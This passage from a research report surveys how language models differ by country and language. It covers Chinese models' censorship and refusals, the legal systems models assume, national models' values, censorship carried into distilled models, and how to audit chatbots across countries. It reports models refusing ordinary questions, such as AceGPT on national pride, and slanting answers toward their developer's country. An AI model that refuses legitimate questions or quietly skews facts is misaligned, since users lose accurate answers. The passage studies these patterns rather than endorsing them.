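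The restrictions vary between models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the claim that its army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests about the claims, compared with 70% of benign requests, which suggests that its caution about politics is unrelated to China.

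These differences rarely affect business use. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight Chinese models refused only 18 of 23,736 attempts at financial questions. Most refusals concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Whether a model refused also depended on which service ran it, so a buyer may be able to avoid some restrictions by switching services.

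### One model in several languages

A global model can give different answers in different languages without anyone intending it. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 World Values Survey questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. Pan and Xu found that a model's origin mattered more, but they counted refusals on sensitive subjects. The two findings could both be true if a model absorbs opinions from the text in each language while its developer's restrictions apply in all of them.

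Language also affects which country's rules a model applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) asked questions whose answers depend on the legal system, without naming a country. Among answers based on a single country's system, American models used the US system 96% of the time in English and the Chinese system 98% of the time in Chinese. Chinese models also used the Chinese system 97% of the time in Chinese, but their English answers were more divided.

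An English speaker in Lagos or Mumbai may therefore get answers that assume American law, even if the lab has not built an American version of its model. The lab could fix this with little effort by telling the model where the user is, though it would have to check for side effects. Few people would object to answers based on the correct local law.

### Do national models answer like their people?

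Some models built for a region differ in the direction their makers might want. In Buyl and colleagues' test, the main axis ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Jais, from the UAE, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative end. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was an outlier at the progressive end when asked in French and Spanish.

But the test compared models with each other, not with Emiratis or Germans, so Jais could be more conservative than the people it serves. Nguyen and Ahmad also cite a 2024 study by Naous and colleagues in which even models trained only on Arabic defaulted to Western cultural assumptions. Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, on their map because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

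A national model can also inherit restrictions from a foreign one. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that DeepSeek R1's censorship carries over to *distilled* models, which are trained on its answers. A ministry that adapts such a model may miss the censorship if it tests the model on its own country's history but not on China's.

A convincing test would compare a survey of the country's people with answers from the national model, from the global model in the local language, and from the global model when told which country the user lives in. If the national model came closest to the survey, its makers would have added something that translation or a line of instructions could not. Buyl and colleagues' panel had no Indian, Korean or Southeast Asian model. High marks on a Korean or Indonesian school exam would not show that a model has local values, because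 such exams test local knowledge.

### One product in several countries

Very few published studies compare the same chatbot's answers across the countries where it is sold. Such comparisons are the most direct way to find out whether labs already make undisclosed local versions. With so few of them, claims either way rest mainly on company statements and leaks.

The closest studies do not isolate the effect of a user's country. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) sets out methods for checking how chatbots restrict election questions across languages and interfaces. It advises keeping the internet location constant, which makes sense for studying language but rules out finding differences by country. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) collected chatbot answers about Islam from users in Australia and Britain. The answers shared core verses on some topics and only general themes on others.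 Users worded their own questions, which could explain the differences, and religious censorship is unlikely in either country.

Most other tests send questions through a lab's programming interface, so they would miss a local version made with filters or instructions in the app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns about this problem and cites evidence that personalisation can also change ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to identical prompts.

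A proper audit would ask the same questions in the same language in every country, using new accounts in the real app and local internet connections. At 200 answers per question in each country, as in the earlier example of the massacre, 500 questions in ten countries would take a million answers, or almost 17,000 hours at one minute each.

If the auditors started with 20 answers per question, they would do a tenth of the work and still catch most drops as large as 90% to 50%. With 500 questions, about 25 would appear to differ between any two countries by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold, so the auditors would have to repeat every question that showed a difference. They would probably miss a small change in emphasis.

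### Why models may be alike without competition

The similarity between models is weak evidence about what the market rewards, because it could have arisen without labs responding to users. Labs train on much of the same public text, then refine their models with similar methods, and sometimes train on answers that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or model-generated text may explain the similarities they found, but labs disclose too little for outsiders to check.

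Shared text can't be the whole explanation. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers when Parikh asked for a vegetable. If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to how common each word is, the favourite in each category would have averaged 12% of answers instead of 63%. In three families of open models, the models moved most towards the usual answers when developers trained them on examples of good replies. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the similarity back to models before post-training. Both findings could be true if the shared text creates a mild preference and post-training strengthens it.

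Post-training can also make models' values less alike. In a comparison of seven open-weight models, six moved towards favouring their developer's country or region after post-training. Qwen 2.5 went from neutral about China to strongly favourable. Mistral's model favoured France only when asked in French.

Post-training on people's preferences can miss values that people hold, because judges can choose only among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of ordinary sets of four answers included one with traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. The models could evidently express those values but seldom did by default.

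This affects the cost of a local version. The budget in an earlier section allotted $400,000 for 120,000 local judgements. If each judgement compared four ordinary answers, only about 18,000 would include a traditional option. Asking for varied answers would raise that to 72,000 for almost no extra money. A lab that skipped this step could pay thousands of local judges and still get a model much like its global one.
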